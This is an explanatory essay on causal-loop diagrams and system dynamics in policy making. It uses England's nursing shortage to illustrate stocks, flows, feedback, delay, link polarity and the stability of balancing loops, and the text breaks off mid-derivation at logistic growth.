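# Feedback Diagrams in Policy Making: Why People Misjudge Complex Systems and What Hand-Drawn Maps Can Do

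## Stocks, flows, feedback and delay

A causal-loop diagram, or map, uses variables and arrows to show how the effects of a decision can change the conditions that prompted it. Officials, managers and consultants use these maps to think about policies whose results arrive late or in unexpected places. The maps come from system dynamics, a discipline that the engineer Jay Forrester founded at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the 1950s to study feedback systems. The discipline starts from the premise that people misjudge such systems. In *Counterintuitive behavior of social systems*, Forrester (1971) argued that social systems mislead us because they behave differently from what our intuition has learned to expect.

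England's nursing shortage is a good test of that claim. On 30 June 2023, the National Health Service (NHS) in England had 43,339 registered nursing vacancies, or 10.6% of posts, according to a library bulletin (NHFT Libraries, *NHS Vacancy Statistics England, April 2015*, 2023). Three years later it had 23,046, or 5.3% (NHS England, *NHS Vacancy Statistics England, April 2015*, 2026). Yet new nurses were struggling to find work that summer. *There’s one ailment Hallam’s nursing degrees can’t prepare you for* (Connolly, 2026) describes a children's nurse in Sheffield who began her degree three years earlier, applied for ten posts after graduating and did not get a single interview.

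### Stocks and flows

A stock is a quantity that builds up or runs down over time. A flow is the rate at which something enters or leaves a stock. The number of nurses a health service employs is a stock. The number who join each year is its inflow, and the number who resign or retire each year is its outflow. Units help to tell the two apart, because a flow is measured in the stock's unit per unit of time, such as nurses per year for a stock of nurses.

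Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008), in *Why don’t well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, use a bathtub to explain the rule that connects them. The water rises only when more flows in than drains out, falls only when more drains out than flows in, and stays level only when the two are equal. The change in a stock, in other words, is its inflow minus its outflow. With S for the stock, I for the inflow and O for the outflow, the rule reads

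dS/dt = I − O

where dS/dt is the rate at which the stock is changing at a given moment. Nobody needs calculus to apply it. A running tally does the same job: take last year's stock, add this year's arrivals and subtract this year's departures. Suppose that a service starts with 10,000 nurses, loses 800 a year and recruits fewer people every year.

| Year | Join | Leave | Net change | Nurses at year's end |
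|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | 800 | +400 | 10,400 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 800 | +200 | 10,600 |
| 3 | 800 | 800 | 0 | 10,600 |
| 4 | 600 | 800 | −200 | 10,400 |

Recruitment falls throughout, but the number of nurses keeps rising until the end of year 2 because recruits still outnumber the nurses who leave. In that year, an opposition politician who complained that recruitment was down by a sixth and a minister who replied that the service had never employed more nurses could both be right. Public debt works the same way. Cronin and colleagues point out that debt accumulates each year's deficit, so even a shrinking deficit adds to it and only a surplus reduces it.

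A shortage is slightly different because it is measured against a target. NHS Providers, which represents NHS trusts, describes a vacancy as the gap between funded posts and the permanent or fixed-term staff who fill them. An employer can close that gap by hiring nurses or by ceasing to fund posts. Dividing the English vacancies by the vacancy rates gives roughly 409,000 funded posts in 2023 and 435,000 in 2026, which would mean that the number of nurses in post grew by about 45,000 while the target also rose. These estimates are rough because the published rates are rounded, the count includes midwives and health visitors, and NHS England is still working on getting trusts to record their funded posts consistently.

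### Feedback loops

A feedback loop is a closed chain of causes in which a change in a variable comes back to affect that same variable. When a hospital has too few nurses, each has more work. Some resign as a result, which worsens the shortage and adds to the workload of those who stay. This is a reinforcing loop, which amplifies a change in any of its variables. The same loop can also work in the hospital's favour. If managers hire enough nurses to ease the workload, fewer resign and staffing improves further. Engineers call such loops positive, whether or not the result is desirable. *System Dynamics Modeling* (Sterman, 2001), an overview by an MIT professor, gives the example of the Cold War arms race, in which each side's new weapons led the other to build more.

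A balancing loop opposes a change in any of its variables. For example, when there is a shortage of nurses, the government pays for more training places, more students graduate, the shortage shrinks, and the government has less reason to fund extra places. Sterman's example is an attractive city, which draws newcomers until unemployment, house prices and traffic make it no more attractive than anywhere else. He argues that all of a system's dynamics, however complex, arise from the interaction of reinforcing and balancing loops.

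The evidence for the loop from workload to resignations is suggestive. In *Causes and effects of hospital nursing shortages to consider potential feedback effects*, Jones and Allin (2025) examined 33 existing reviews, mostly concerned with high-income countries, and counted how many listed each factor as a cause of shortages and how many listed it as an effect. Stress and burnout appeared as a cause in 18 reviews and as an effect in 15. For understaffing and high workload the numbers were 16 and 9, and for high turnover 16 and 10. A reinforcing loop would produce this sort of overlap, but the counts measure how often researchers mention a factor, not how strongly it acts, and only five of the reviews discussed feedback explicitly. Official planners often leave the loop out. Jones and Allin cite the 2023 NHS workforce plan as an example of linear modelling, which traces how causes lead to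 outcomes but not how those outcomes affect the causes.

### Delay

A delay is the time between a cause and its effect, or between an event and the news of it. In the training loop, it lasts at least as long as a nursing degree. According to a government answer to a parliamentary question in Parallel Parliament's *Midwives and Nurses*, the number of students starting nursing and midwifery degrees rose sharply in 2020/21 and 2021/22, then fell by 9% and by a further 14%. The department therefore expected new registrations to fall by similar amounts in 2025/26 and 2026/27. Any students enrolled by then would qualify too late to make up the difference.

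Delay in a balancing loop postpones the benefit and can also make the system overshoot its target and swing back. For example, a service might have 10,000 funded posts and 9,000 nurses, with an ordinary intake of students that exactly replaces the nurses who leave. Each year the planners add extra training places equal to half the gap, or cut places by half of any surplus. Students take three years to qualify.

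In year 0 the planners add 500 places. In years 1 and 2 none of the extra students has graduated and the gap is still 1,000 nurses, so the planners add another 500 places each year. The service has 9,500 nurses in year 3 and reaches the 10,000 it needs in year 4, but another 750 extra students are still in training. By year 6 it has 10,750 nurses for 10,000 posts. By then the planners have begun to cut places, but the cuts also take three years to work and go too far, and in year 12 the service is again more than 500 nurses short.

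The planners' own rule produced the whole swing, since the number of posts never changed and no outside shock hit the service. The rule left out the students already in training, who are a stock in their own right. If the planners had subtracted those students from the gap before setting each new intake, the service would have approached 10,000 nurses without overshooting. Sterman reports that people commonly ignore delays even when they have been told about them.

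This same overshoot may explain part of the unemployment among nursing graduates in 2026, since the nurse in Sheffield enrolled when England had almost twice as many vacancies as when she qualified. But 23,046 vacancies is far from a surplus of nurses. The Royal College of Nursing's *Nursing students face unemployment despite NHS vacancies* (2026) instead blames recruitment practices, and says graduates are blocked from a third of entry-level jobs. In Wales, Harland's *Hundreds of new nurses and midwives not offered NHS roles* (2026) reported in June that hundreds of graduates had no NHS post because there were too few vacancies. By October, after a ministerial summit, 253 more of them were in work and there were enough vacancies for the rest, according to the Welsh Government's *253 additional nursing graduates secure posts across NHS Wales*. Because the problem eased within four months,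 the number of students who enrolled three years earlier cannot be its only cause.

### Effects that level off

In a linear relationship, doubling the cause doubles the effect. Many relationships in a health service are nonlinear, and often the effect levels off, or saturates, as the cause increases. According to the New Zealand Nurses Organisation's *Employing graduate nurses will help keep them in nursing and the country* (2026), primary care employers in New Zealand filled only about 250 of 400 places for graduate nurses in one financial year because they were too stretched to mentor more. The organisation is a union that was campaigning for better pay in primary care at the time, so its explanation may not be the full story. If it is right, each place up to about the 250th added one working nurse, but further places added none, and funding 800 places instead of 400 would not have added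 any more.

Saturation can also change which loop matters most. As long as experienced nurses have time to mentor graduates, the training loop can pull a service out of a shortage. Once they have no time left, extra graduates make little difference, while resignations keep removing the people who could have mentored them. Modellers use the term loop dominance to describe which feedback loop has the most influence on a variable's behaviour at a given time. Sterman illustrates a shift in dominance with the sales of a new product. At first, buyers recruit more buyers by word of mouth and sales accelerate. Later, few people are left to recruit and sales slow. The shift occurs when the rate of adoption peaks.

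### Dynamic complexity

None of this requires a large system. Sterman distinguishes combinatorial complexity, which comes from the number of components or possible choices, from dynamic complexity, which comes from how the parts of a system interact over time. Scheduling an airline's crews or a large hospital's staff is combinatorially complex because the best timetable has to be found among an enormous number of possible ones. The Beer Distribution Game, a classroom board game about a supply chain, is dynamically complex even though it has only one product and each player has one supplier and one customer. Players can learn the rules in fifteen minutes, but they still run up costs ten times higher than necessary.

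Cronin and colleagues attribute dynamic complexity to multiple feedback processes, time delays, nonlinearities and accumulations. The nursing example has all of these with barely half a dozen variables. As a result, a policy's early results can be a poor guide to its later ones. Releasing experienced nurses from the wards to mentor graduates increases the workload this year but reduces it in later years. Compulsory overtime fills the rota at once but may well cause burnout that leaves shifts unfilled later, so a manager who compared the two policies after six months would probably choose overtime.

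### Mental models, maps and simulation models

That manager would be relying on a mental model, a person's picture of how a system works. Doyle and Ford (1997), in *Mental Models Concepts for System Dynamics Research*, trace the term's use in system dynamics to Forrester, who observed that nobody has a city or a government in his head, only selected concepts and relationships that stand for the real thing. He considered these pictures fuzzy and incomplete. They also tend to lack feedback loops. Sterman cites studies that found virtually none in the cognitive maps of political leaders, who concentrated on particular decisions and their likely consequences. "More training places mean fewer vacancies" is a mental model of this type, true but incomplete.

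A causal-loop diagram puts such beliefs on paper as variables connected by arrows. Each arrow has a plus or minus sign to show the direction of the effect, and the diagram shows where the arrows form loops. It contains no equations. A simulation model is a set of equations for stocks and flows that a computer solves step by step over time. In Sterman's account, a modeller turns the diagram into a simulation model by marking which variables are stocks and which are flows, writing the equations, and estimating the numbers in them from statistics, comparable cases or expert opinion.

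The example of the planners and their training places is a simulation model small enough to run by hand. A map of the same service would show the balancing loop and the delay, but not that the surplus reaches 750 in year 6 or whether the swings die away. The swings slowly die away if the planners add half the gap each year and grow if they add the whole gap, but the map would look the same in both cases. Practitioners disagree about how much this limits the usefulness of maps.

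### Where system dynamics came from

During the Second World War Forrester worked at MIT on servomechanisms, feedback devices that controlled radar antennas and gun mounts. In 1956 he moved to MIT's new school of management, where he met people from the manufacturer General Electric. Forrester recalls in *The beginning of system dynamics* that they could not understand why their household appliance factories would run extra shifts at one time and dismiss half the workforce a few years later. He asked how the company made its hiring and inventory decisions instead of settling for the easy explanation, the business cycle. In a notebook, he drew columns for inventories, employees and orders and worked out the effects of those decisions week by week. He found that employment could swing even if orders stayed constant. The System Dynamics Society's *Jay W. Forrester and the History of System Dynamics*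 treats these pencil calculations as the beginning of the field, and Lane (2022), in *Fons et origo*, treats Forrester's book *Industrial Dynamics* (1961) as its founding publication. The field took the broader name "system dynamics" later in the 1960s. Lane quotes a largely favourable 1963 review that nonetheless called Forrester's way of setting the numbers in his models "somewhat cavalier".

The General Electric case shows that a company's own rules can generate a cycle that its managers blame on the economy. It does not show how common such mistakes are, and Forrester found the cause by calculating rather than by drawing a diagram. The remaining questions are how badly people judge stocks, loops and delays using only their mental models, and how much better they judge them with a map.

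## How a causal-loop diagram is drawn and read

Drawing a causal-loop diagram takes only a pencil and paper. According to the *Causal Loop Diagrams Handbook Summary* (2024) from the Cascade Institute, a Canadian research centre, drawing them requires no specialised knowledge, but the diagrams can be counter-intuitive. Much of the difficulty comes from the plus and minus signs, whose usual definition is wrong for some of the most important arrows on a map. The nursing shortage is a useful example for learning the method and seeing where it goes wrong.

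### Problem, boundary and variables

Modellers begin with a pattern over time. Luna-Reyes (2003), in *Model Conceptualization*, reviewed how textbooks teach this stage and found that across the years they taught the same two steps, which are to describe the problem as a pattern and then propose a structure of causes that could produce it. "Nursing" is too vague to map. A usable problem, for an invented hospital, would be that it has been short of nurses for five years, spends more each year on agency staff (temporary nurses hired by the shift from an outside company), and never gets more than a few months' relief from them. A rough graph of vacancies and agency spending is enough to start with, and modellers can leave out anything that does not help explain it.

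The next step is to choose a boundary by deciding what belongs inside the loops and what acts on them from outside. The numbers of patients and funded posts both matter to this hospital, but over a few years the shortage may have little effect on either, so they can sit at the edge of the map, with arrows leading out and none leading in. This judgement could be wrong. If the hospital responds to a long shortage by no longer funding the empty posts, funded posts belong inside a loop.

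Beginners often put an outside trigger inside the loop. Kastens, Wakeland and Shipley (2024), in *Developing and Field-testing a Rubric for Evaluating Students' Causal Loop Diagrams*, gave 17 psychology students a baker's account of how a tiny bakery can help revive a neighbourhood that lacks fresh food. Fifteen of them put the bakeries in the loop. The researchers thought a bakery was better drawn as the outside trigger that starts the recovery, since a dozen bakeries in one neighbourhood would ruin each other. As the neighbourhood recovers, the number of local shops of all kinds grows instead. By the researchers' test, anything in a loop must both affect and respond to something else in the loop.

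Each variable's name must be a noun for a quantity that can rise or fall, and it must not imply a direction. O'Reilly's textbook chapter *Causal Loop Diagrams* allows "sales" but not "increased sales" or "sales planning". Kastens and colleagues use the loop between air temperature and Arctic ice to show why the name shouldn't imply a direction. "Air temperature rises" fits only the present warming, whereas "air temperature" also fits the ancient periods when the same loop ran the other way and ice spread almost to the equator. Names should also be specific. *Selecting Variable Names for Causal Loop Diagrams*, an article in the managers' magazine The Systems Thinker, changes "employee investment" to "HR budget" once it is clear that the budget is what matters. The hospital's map should likewise have "recruitment budget" rather than "commitment to staff".

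### Arrows, signs and loops

An arrow from one variable to another means a change in the first causes a change in the second. Other things equal, a plus sign means the two move in the same direction, and a minus sign means they move in opposite directions. This definition is good enough for a first draft, but it will need correcting.

George Richardson, in *Problems in Causal Loop Diagrams Revisited*, advises beginners to take each arrow separately and always imagine an increase in the variable at its tail. For example, more nurses in post mean less work for each nurse, so that arrow gets a minus. More work leads to more burnout, and more burnout leads to more resignations, so both of those arrows get a plus. More resignations leave fewer nurses in post, so that arrow gets a minus. The advice prevents a common mistake, in which someone who starts with a fall in the number of nurses notices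 that the workload rises and may write a plus because something went up.

These four arrows lead from nurses in post back to nurses in post, so they form a feedback loop. A loop is reinforcing if it has an even number of minus signs, including zero, and balancing if it has an odd number. This one has two, so it is reinforcing. The rule works because each minus sign reverses the direction of a change, and two reversals cancel out.

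Sterman, in The Systems Thinker's *Fine-Tuning Your Causal Loop Diagrams—Part I*, calls counting "the fast way", but it is easy to miscount or to mislabel an arrow. "The right way" is to imagine a small change in one variable and follow it around the loop to see whether the loop reinforces or opposes it. This helps only if the mapmaker thinks afresh about each cause instead of reading off the signs already drawn. Alberta CoLab's teaching guide *Causal Loop Diagram*, on a Canadian provincial government's site, has the counting rule backwards, with even for balancing and odd for "snowball". By that rule, savings that earn interest would form a balancing loop.

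Mapmakers show a delay by writing "delay" beside an arrow or drawing two short strokes across it. In The Systems Thinker's *Fine-Tuning Your Causal Loop Diagrams—Part II*, Sterman recommends marking delays that are long enough to matter for the problem. Some are physical, like the three years of a nursing degree, and others involve information, like the months it takes to collect vacancy figures. He adds that a delay always involves a stock. In the delay between funding a training place and gaining a nurse, the stock is the students in training, which the planners in the earlier example forgot. Sterman also advises separating actual conditions from perceived ones. Planners respond to reported vacancies, which can differ from the true shortage, and a more detailed map would show both.

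Finally, each loop gets a letter (R for reinforcing or B for balancing), a number and a name. Sterman suggests letting the people who work in the system choose the names, such as "Burnout" for a loop in which overtime eventually lowers productivity.

### Testing the links

A first draft of the hospital's map might include a plausible but mistaken plus arrow from nurse shortage to workload. Asking how the shortage affects workload reveals the mistake, because the hospital could halve its shortage by abolishing half of its empty posts without reducing anyone's work on the wards. Workload depends on the number of patients and the number of nurses, so the corrected map has arrows to workload from those two variables. The shortage affects only the planners who decide how many training places to fund.

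Kastens and Shipley (2025), in *Cognitive Analysis of a Systems Thinking Educational Assignment*, recommend asking whether each link has a plausible mechanism and whether there is evidence that the effect tends to follow the cause. The second question matters because people are easily satisfied with an answer to the first. They cite experiments by Deanna Kuhn in which schoolchildren, undergraduates, jurors and people in a station waiting room all gave too much weight to a plausible theory and too little to the evidence. Burns and Musa (2001), in *Structural Validation of Causal Loop Diagrams*, propose asking whether a connection is convincing "at face value", which helps to check whether readers will follow the map but is a poor test of whether it is true.

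A correlation alone does not justify an arrow. In Sterman's example, ice cream sales and murders both rise in hot weather, but banning ice cream would not prevent murders. Cause is harder to judge in nursing. If hospitals with large agency bills also have many vacancies, the vacancies may cause the agency spending, the spending may cause the vacancies, or both.

When a link needs a lot of explaining, The Open University's *causal loop diagrams* suggests redefining the variables or adding another one between them. For example, an arrow from workload to recruits puzzles most readers without "mentoring time" in the middle. Busy nurses have no time to train graduates, so the hospital takes on fewer of them.

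A neatly drawn map can still contain faulty links. In the test by Kastens and colleagues, many students' maps looked good at a glance, with arrows, letters and a sign in the centre, but contained links that proved unsound on closer inspection, such as one from "food deserts" to "jobs". One student drew plain lines instead of arrows and gave the loop no sign, yet explained the neighbourhood's recovery better than many classmates. Four geoscientists who took a similar test averaged 4.6 out of 5 for their choice of variables but only 2.8 for explaining how the loop affected the larger system. One of them also seems to have taken a "negative" loop to mean a harmful one.

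Some people read an arrow as showing sequence ("and then") instead of cause ("and so"). Getting up, for example, comes before going to work but does not cause it. Kastens and Shipley suspect that this confusion makes loops harder to accept, since time does not run in circles. They cite research by Barbara Tversky's team in which 80% of students asked to draw a daily cycle of waking, working, coming home and sleeping drew it as a line. In Kastens and Shipley's own unpublished early study, the most common mistake in drawing a feedback loop was failing to close it.

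### The full map of the nursing shortage

The hospital's finished map has 13 variables, 17 arrows and five loops. In the table, each sign applies to the arrow that follows it. "Recruits" means the nurses who join the permanent staff each year.

| Loop | Path | Minus signs | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 Burnout | nurses in post −→ workload +→ (delay) burnout +→ resignations −→ nurses in post | 2 | Reinforcing |
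| B1 Training | nurses in post −→ nurse shortage +→ training places +→ (delay) recruits +→ nurses in post | 1 | Balancing |
| B2 Agency cover | workload +→ agency shifts −→ workload | 1 | Balancing |
| R2 Agency bill | workload +→ agency shifts +→ agency spending −→ recruitment budget +→ (delay) recruits +→ nurses in post −→ workload | 2 | Reinforcing |
| R3 No time to teach | workload −→ mentoring time +→ recruits +→ nurses in post −→ workload | 2 | Reinforcing |

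The other two arrows come from outside the loops. More patients mean more work, and more funded posts mean a larger shortage for any given number of nurses.

Suppose several nurses leave in the same month. The workload rises, ward managers book agency shifts, and within days the workload falls again. This quick fix is loop B2. But the hospital pays for the shifts with money it would otherwise have spent on recruitment. Fewer permanent nurses join over the following year, the workload climbs again, and the managers book still more agency shifts. This loop, R2, would explain why the agency bill keeps growing while the shortage persists. Until the recruits arrive, R1 and R3 make matters worse, because overworked nurses resign and those who remain have less time to teach.

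The map is a hypothesis about the hospital, and someone who knows its accounts could refute part of it. If the hospital pays agency staff from a separate fund, there is no arrow from agency spending to the recruitment budget, and loop R2 disappears. If the arrow exists, its sign still does not show whether the hospital loses two recruits a year or fifty.

Sterman also recommends showing the goal of every balancing loop, which prompts people to ask who set it. The training loop's goal is the number of funded posts. The agency loop's goal, which the map leaves out for simplicity, is the workload that ward managers consider safe. Adding it would draw attention to the possibility that managers who get used to heavier workloads might book fewer agency shifts and regard the problem as solved.

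Showing all five loops at once would confuse most audiences. Sterman puts the limit of short-term memory at five to nine chunks and advises presenting a map in stages, with a small diagram for each part of the story. Kastens and Shipley put the limit at three to five items, so even two variables and two arrows might strain a person's memory. They also see this limit as a reason to draw maps, because people can settle one link, put it on paper and move on to the next.

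### What a plus sign means

Most guides define link polarity by the direction of change. In the OECD's map of Irish transport, for example, a red arrow means that an increase in one variable leads to an increase in the other, and a decrease leads to a decrease. This definition causes no problems for many links, but it fails for a flow into a stock.

The invented health service in the earlier table shows how the popular definition fails. Between years 1 and 2, recruitment fell from 1,200 to 1,000 nurses a year. Under that definition, the plus arrow from recruits to nurses in post means the number of nurses should also have fallen, but it rose from 10,400 to 10,600.

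Under the careful definition, which Burns takes from Sterman's textbook in *Validation of Causal Loop Diagrams*, a positive link means that a rise in the cause leaves the effect higher than it would otherwise have been, and a fall leaves it lower. If recruitment had stayed at 1,200, the service would have had 10,800 nurses at the end of year 2. It had 200 fewer, so the plus sign is correct even though the number of nurses went up.

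The difference between the definitions can be written in two lines. If an inflow changes by ΔI and stays at its new level for t years, while the outflow O does not react, then

effect of the change on the stock = ΔI × t

actual change in the stock = (I − O) × t

where I is the new inflow. The sign on the arrow describes the first line, but people tend to read it as a description of the second. A cut in recruitment makes the first line negative. The second stays positive as long as more people join than leave.

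Richardson first published this objection in 1986 and returned to it in 1997, when the popular definition had spread along with a notation that labels arrows "s" for same and "o" for opposite. His example is an epidemic in which, for simplicity, nobody recovers. The infection rate rises at first, then falls as fewer people are left to infect. Throughout, the number of sick people only grows and the number of susceptible people only shrinks. An "s" on the arrow from the infection rate to the sick is therefore false once the rate starts to fall. He argues that this problem is general, because every loop in a complete account of a system must contain a stock, and so must have at least one arrow for which "same" or "opposite" is wrong.

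The hospital's map supports his point. Four of its five loops pass through recruits or resignations into the stock of nurses. Only the agency loop, B2, has no obvious stock. Richardson considers loops without a stock incomplete, able to tell "at best only a loose story". The stock missing from B2 is probably the managers' impression of the workload, which builds up over several shifts before anyone calls an agency.

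Richardson accepts that the careful definition is correct but complains that it hides the real issue, which is that one variable is a stock and the other a flow. He prefers to give each sign two readings. A plus means either "adds to" or "changes in the same direction", and a minus means either "subtracts from" or "changes in the opposite direction". Recruits, for example, add to the number of nurses even when recruitment is falling. The letters "s" and "o" cannot mean "adds to" or "subtracts from", so he would allow them only on arrows that do not run from a flow to a stock.

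Many teachers disagree. SERC's *Using Causal Loop Diagrams to depict feedback loops*, a guide from a science-teaching centre at an American college, recommends the letters because students tend to assume that a plus means the next variable will increase. People do make both mistakes, but neither SERC nor Richardson gives figures for how often they make them under each notation. Richardson's advice to imagine an increase at the tail of every arrow addresses the mistake SERC describes fairly well, whereas the letters do nothing to prevent the one he describes. Plus and minus therefore seem safer for policies about nurses, debt or housing, which are all stocks.

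### Twenty-four cases and a call for a ban

In *Causality and diagrams for system dynamics*, Schaffernicht found that his business students in Chile strongly preferred the popular definition even after he had taught them the careful one. He counted the possible cases to find out how many deceptive examples he could set them. A cause and its effect can each jump up or down, which gives four combinations. The effect may already have been rising, level or falling, which makes 12. It may also respond with a change of slope instead of a jump, which makes 24.

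Most of his students called a link negative when the cause went up and the effect went down, although the effect stayed above the path it would otherwise have followed. Such a link is positive. The health service in the earlier table would be an example if, in a fifth year, it recruited 700 nurses instead of 600 while 800 left. The number of nurses would fall from 10,400 to 10,300, and a newspaper could easily conclude that recruiting more nurses does not help. Without the extra recruits, the number would have fallen to 10,200.

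Schaffernicht raises two further objections that the careful definition does not resolve. First, a steady flow has effects even when it does not change. If 1,200 nurses join each year and 800 leave, the total grows by 400 a year, but an arrow whose sign describes changes cannot show this. Second, an ordinary arrow cannot show that the effect builds up gradually. He concludes that only experienced modellers should use causal-loop diagrams and that teachers should stop using them. He had begun to replace them in his own course materials.

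His logic is sound, but the ban does not follow from it. He reports his students' difficulties without comparing them with those of a class that learned from a different kind of drawing. His main example, a population with births and deaths, has no feedback loop, so, as he admits, it cannot show the map's main advantage. He also suggests the milder course of teaching maps and stock-and-flow models together.

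### Links that change sign

Sometimes people cannot agree whether an arrow should have a plus or a minus because the direction of the effect depends on the level of the cause. In Sterman's example, raising a product's price brings in more money per sale but reduces the number of sales, so revenue may rise or fall. He recommends replacing the ambiguous arrow with two paths, a positive one through revenue per sale and a negative one through the quantity sold.

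Compulsory overtime in a hospital might work the same way. A few extra hours fill more shifts, but beyond some point exhausted nurses call in sick and extra overtime leaves more shifts empty. A single arrow from overtime to filled shifts would need a plus sign at low levels of overtime and a minus sign at high ones. Replacing it with two routes, one through hours worked and one through sickness, gives each route a fixed sign and makes it clear what people disagree about. The map still does not show at what level of overtime the shifts lost to sickness outnumber those filled by the extra hours.

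The sign of a whole loop can depend on levels too. Richardson (1984), in *Loop Polarity, Loop Dominance, and the Concept of Dominant Polarity*, defines the polarity of the simplest kind of loop, with one stock x and one inflow ẋ, as the sign of

dẋ/dx

The loop is reinforcing if a larger stock increases the inflow and balancing if a larger stock reduces it. If we treat the buyers of the new product in Sterman's earlier example as a single stock, the derivative is positive while sales accelerate and negative once they slow.

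### Archetypes

Some combinations of loops occur so often that practitioners have named them. These system archetypes include "fixes that fail", in which a remedy quickly relieves a symptom but has a delayed side effect that makes the symptom worse. On a map, this pattern appears as a balancing loop and a slower reinforcing loop that both include the remedy, as B2 and R2 both include agency shifts. In "limits to growth", a reinforcing loop drives growth until a balancing loop slows it. Richardson calls his epidemic example a variant of this pattern.

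Archetypes appeal because they let people apply a lesson from one problem to another. Kastens and Shipley point out that maps of a pandemic, a wildfire and a clash between police and protesters resemble one another, although television reports of the three look nothing alike. They hypothesize that seeing many such maps helps people form a general idea of a reinforcing loop. A manager who knows the "fixes that fail" archetype can at least ask what using agency staff now will cost next year.

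The same ability to see likenesses can mislead. Kastens and Shipley warn that people may match a new situation to the wrong archetype, or match it by superficial features. A situation may also fit more than one archetype. The nurse map is an example of "fixes that fail", but it also fits "shifting the burden", in which a quick remedy undermines a more lasting one, here permanent recruitment. Someone who recognises the first archetype may stop looking for evidence too early and seek a cheaper agency, whereas the second might lead them to protect the recruitment budget.

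Even a careful match may leave the argument unresolved. Don Seville, in The Systems Thinker's *Entry Points to Modeling*, describes a components manufacturer where some managers wanted to win enough orders to keep the plant as full as possible. Others feared that a full plant would become inflexible and its staff stressed, which would hurt its reputation and eventually its sales. Both theories were plausible, and both could be drawn as loop diagrams. The managers then used a simulation model. With a fixed market and fixed capacity, production held steady when they aimed to use 70% or 75% of capacity, but at 78% or 82% orders soon fell sharply and later recovered. Neither diagram could have shown that the threshold lay between 75% and 78%.

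### Stock-and-flow diagrams

The stock-and-flow diagram, an older kind of drawing in system dynamics, visibly distinguishes stocks from flows. Each stock is a box, and each flow is a pipe into or out of a box, with a valve on it. Thin arrows show what controls the valves. In the hospital's diagram, one pipe carries new students into a box of students in training. A second carries graduates from that box into the box of nurses in post, and a third carries out nurses who resign. A thin arrow runs from burnout to the valve on the resignation pipe.

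People looking at this drawing are unlikely to think that a narrower inflow must lower the level in the box. The drawing also shows the delay in training as a group of students, which planners would find harder to forget. Another advantage is that one pipe can replace two arrows. Richardson's epidemic map needs two arrows from the infection rate, a minus to the susceptible and a plus to the sick. The stock-and-flow version needs only one pipe, because each person who leaves the susceptible group enters the sick group.

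Stock-and-flow diagrams use more symbols than causal-loop diagrams and make the loop harder to see. Kastens and colleagues chose causal-loop diagrams for their students because they take less time to introduce, resemble the diagrams in science textbooks and make the loop stand out. Schaffernicht finds the stock-and-flow diagram no harder to draw for his population example, but he doubts that its boxes and pipes make much difference until a computer runs the model and shows the stock changing.

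Richardson would draw full stocks and flows for some audiences and, for others, a causal-loop diagram with plus and minus signs and a box around each obvious stock. On the nurse map, the second option means putting a box around "nurses in post" and reading the arrows from recruits and resignations as "adds to" and "subtracts from".

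## What the arrows and signs can determine mathematically

The training loop on the hospital's map has one minus sign and a delay. It is a balancing loop, so it opposes a shortage, but it can close the shortage smoothly, overshoot and settle, or swing more and more widely. A reader might well expect the shortage to close. Schaffernicht lists the steps that lead a student to such a forecast: distinguish the variables, find the links and their signs, find the loop, work out its sign, and finally conjecture how it will behave. The last step requires information that the map does not contain.

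### One balancing loop, three outcomes

Let g(t) be the shortfall of nurses in year t, with a negative g meaning a surplus. The shortfall has stood at 100 for three years. Because training takes time, each year's correction is a fraction k of the shortfall two years earlier:

g(t + 1) = g(t) − k g(t − 2)

The planners in the first example added places equal to half the gap, so they followed this rule with k = 0.5. Three other values of k each produce a different pattern over time.

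| Year | k = 0.1 | k = 0.4 | k = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 90 | 60 | 20 |
| 2 | 80 | 20 | −60 |
| 3 | 70 | −20 | −140 |
| 4 | 61 | −44 | −156 |
| 5 | 53 | −52 | −108 |
| 8 | 35 | −6 | 215 |
| 11 | 23 | 25 | −63 |
| 13 | 17 | 11 | −320 |

With k = 0.4, the planners are still responding to the original shortfall of 100 in each of the first three years. They remove 40 each time, or 120 in all, which creates a surplus. The surplus peaks at 52 in year 5, and the next shortfall peaks at only 25 in year 11, so the swings are shrinking. With k = 0.8, each swing is larger than the one before, so the planners would make the problem worse by trying harder to solve it. No real hospital could follow that path for long, since it would run out of money or applicants.

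To find where a smooth decline gives way to overshooting, suppose that each year's shortfall is the same multiple x of the previous year's. Substituting this into the equation gives

k = x²(1 − x)

For x between 0 and 1, the right-hand side is never more than 4/27, or about 0.148, which it reaches when x = 2/3. If k is larger than that, no steady decline fits the equation and the shortfall overshoots. The swings still die away as long as k is small enough. Matsunaga, in *The asymptotic stability of x(n+1) − x(n) + Ax(n−k) = 0*, gives the exact condition. With d for the delay in years, it is

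0 < k < 2 cos(dπ / (2d + 1))

For a two-year delay, the upper limit is about 0.618. At exactly that limit, the swings stay the same size and the shortfall returns every ten years. Repeating both calculations for other delays shows how quickly the planners' range of choices narrows as the delay lengthens.

| Delay in years | No overshoot up to k = | Swings die away below k = |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
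| 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.148 | 0.618 |
| 3 | 0.105 | 0.445 |

Correcting half the shortfall each year therefore eventually closes the gap with a two-year delay but produces growing swings with a three-year delay. A map marks both delays with the same two strokes across an arrow. *Stability region for logistic difference equations* (2015) gives the same stability limit for small disturbances in a nonlinear model of population growth, where a longer delay can also make a stable population unstable.

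### Adding the resignation loop

The burnout loop on the hospital's map works against the planners. Suppose the extra resignations it causes each year equal a fraction r of the current shortfall:

g(t + 1) = g(t) + r g(t) − k g(t − 2)

With k still at 0.1, the value that closed the shortfall smoothly, the outcome depends on r. If r is 0.05, resignations add 5 to the shortfall in the first year while training removes 10, and the shortfall shrinks to 74 after five years and 53 after ten. If r is 0.10, the two loops cancel out and the shortfall stays at 100. If r is 0.15, it grows to 132 after five years and 178 after ten. The map is the same in all three cases, with one reinforcing loop, one balancing loop and identical signs. The full hospital map has three reinforcing loops and two balancing ones, but that count is no evidence that the shortage will grow.

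When r is 0.15, the planners can fix the shortfall by training more nurses only if k is between 0.15 and about 0.58. Below that range, resignations outpace training, and above it, the delay makes the swings grow. Without the resignation loop, any k between zero and 0.618 would eventually have worked, so the loop narrows the range at both ends. The planners don't need precise figures, since rough estimates of r near 0.15 and k near 0.3 would be enough for them to predict that the shortfall will overshoot and then settle.

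### When dominance shifts

In these examples r and k are fixed, so the loop that wins at the start keeps winning. In many systems, however, the strength of a loop depends on the size of a stock, and loop dominance can pass from one loop to another without any change in the map. The new product whose sales accelerate and then slow is an example of what mathematicians call logistic growth. For x buyers in a market of M people, a simple version is

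dx/dt = a x (1 − x/M)

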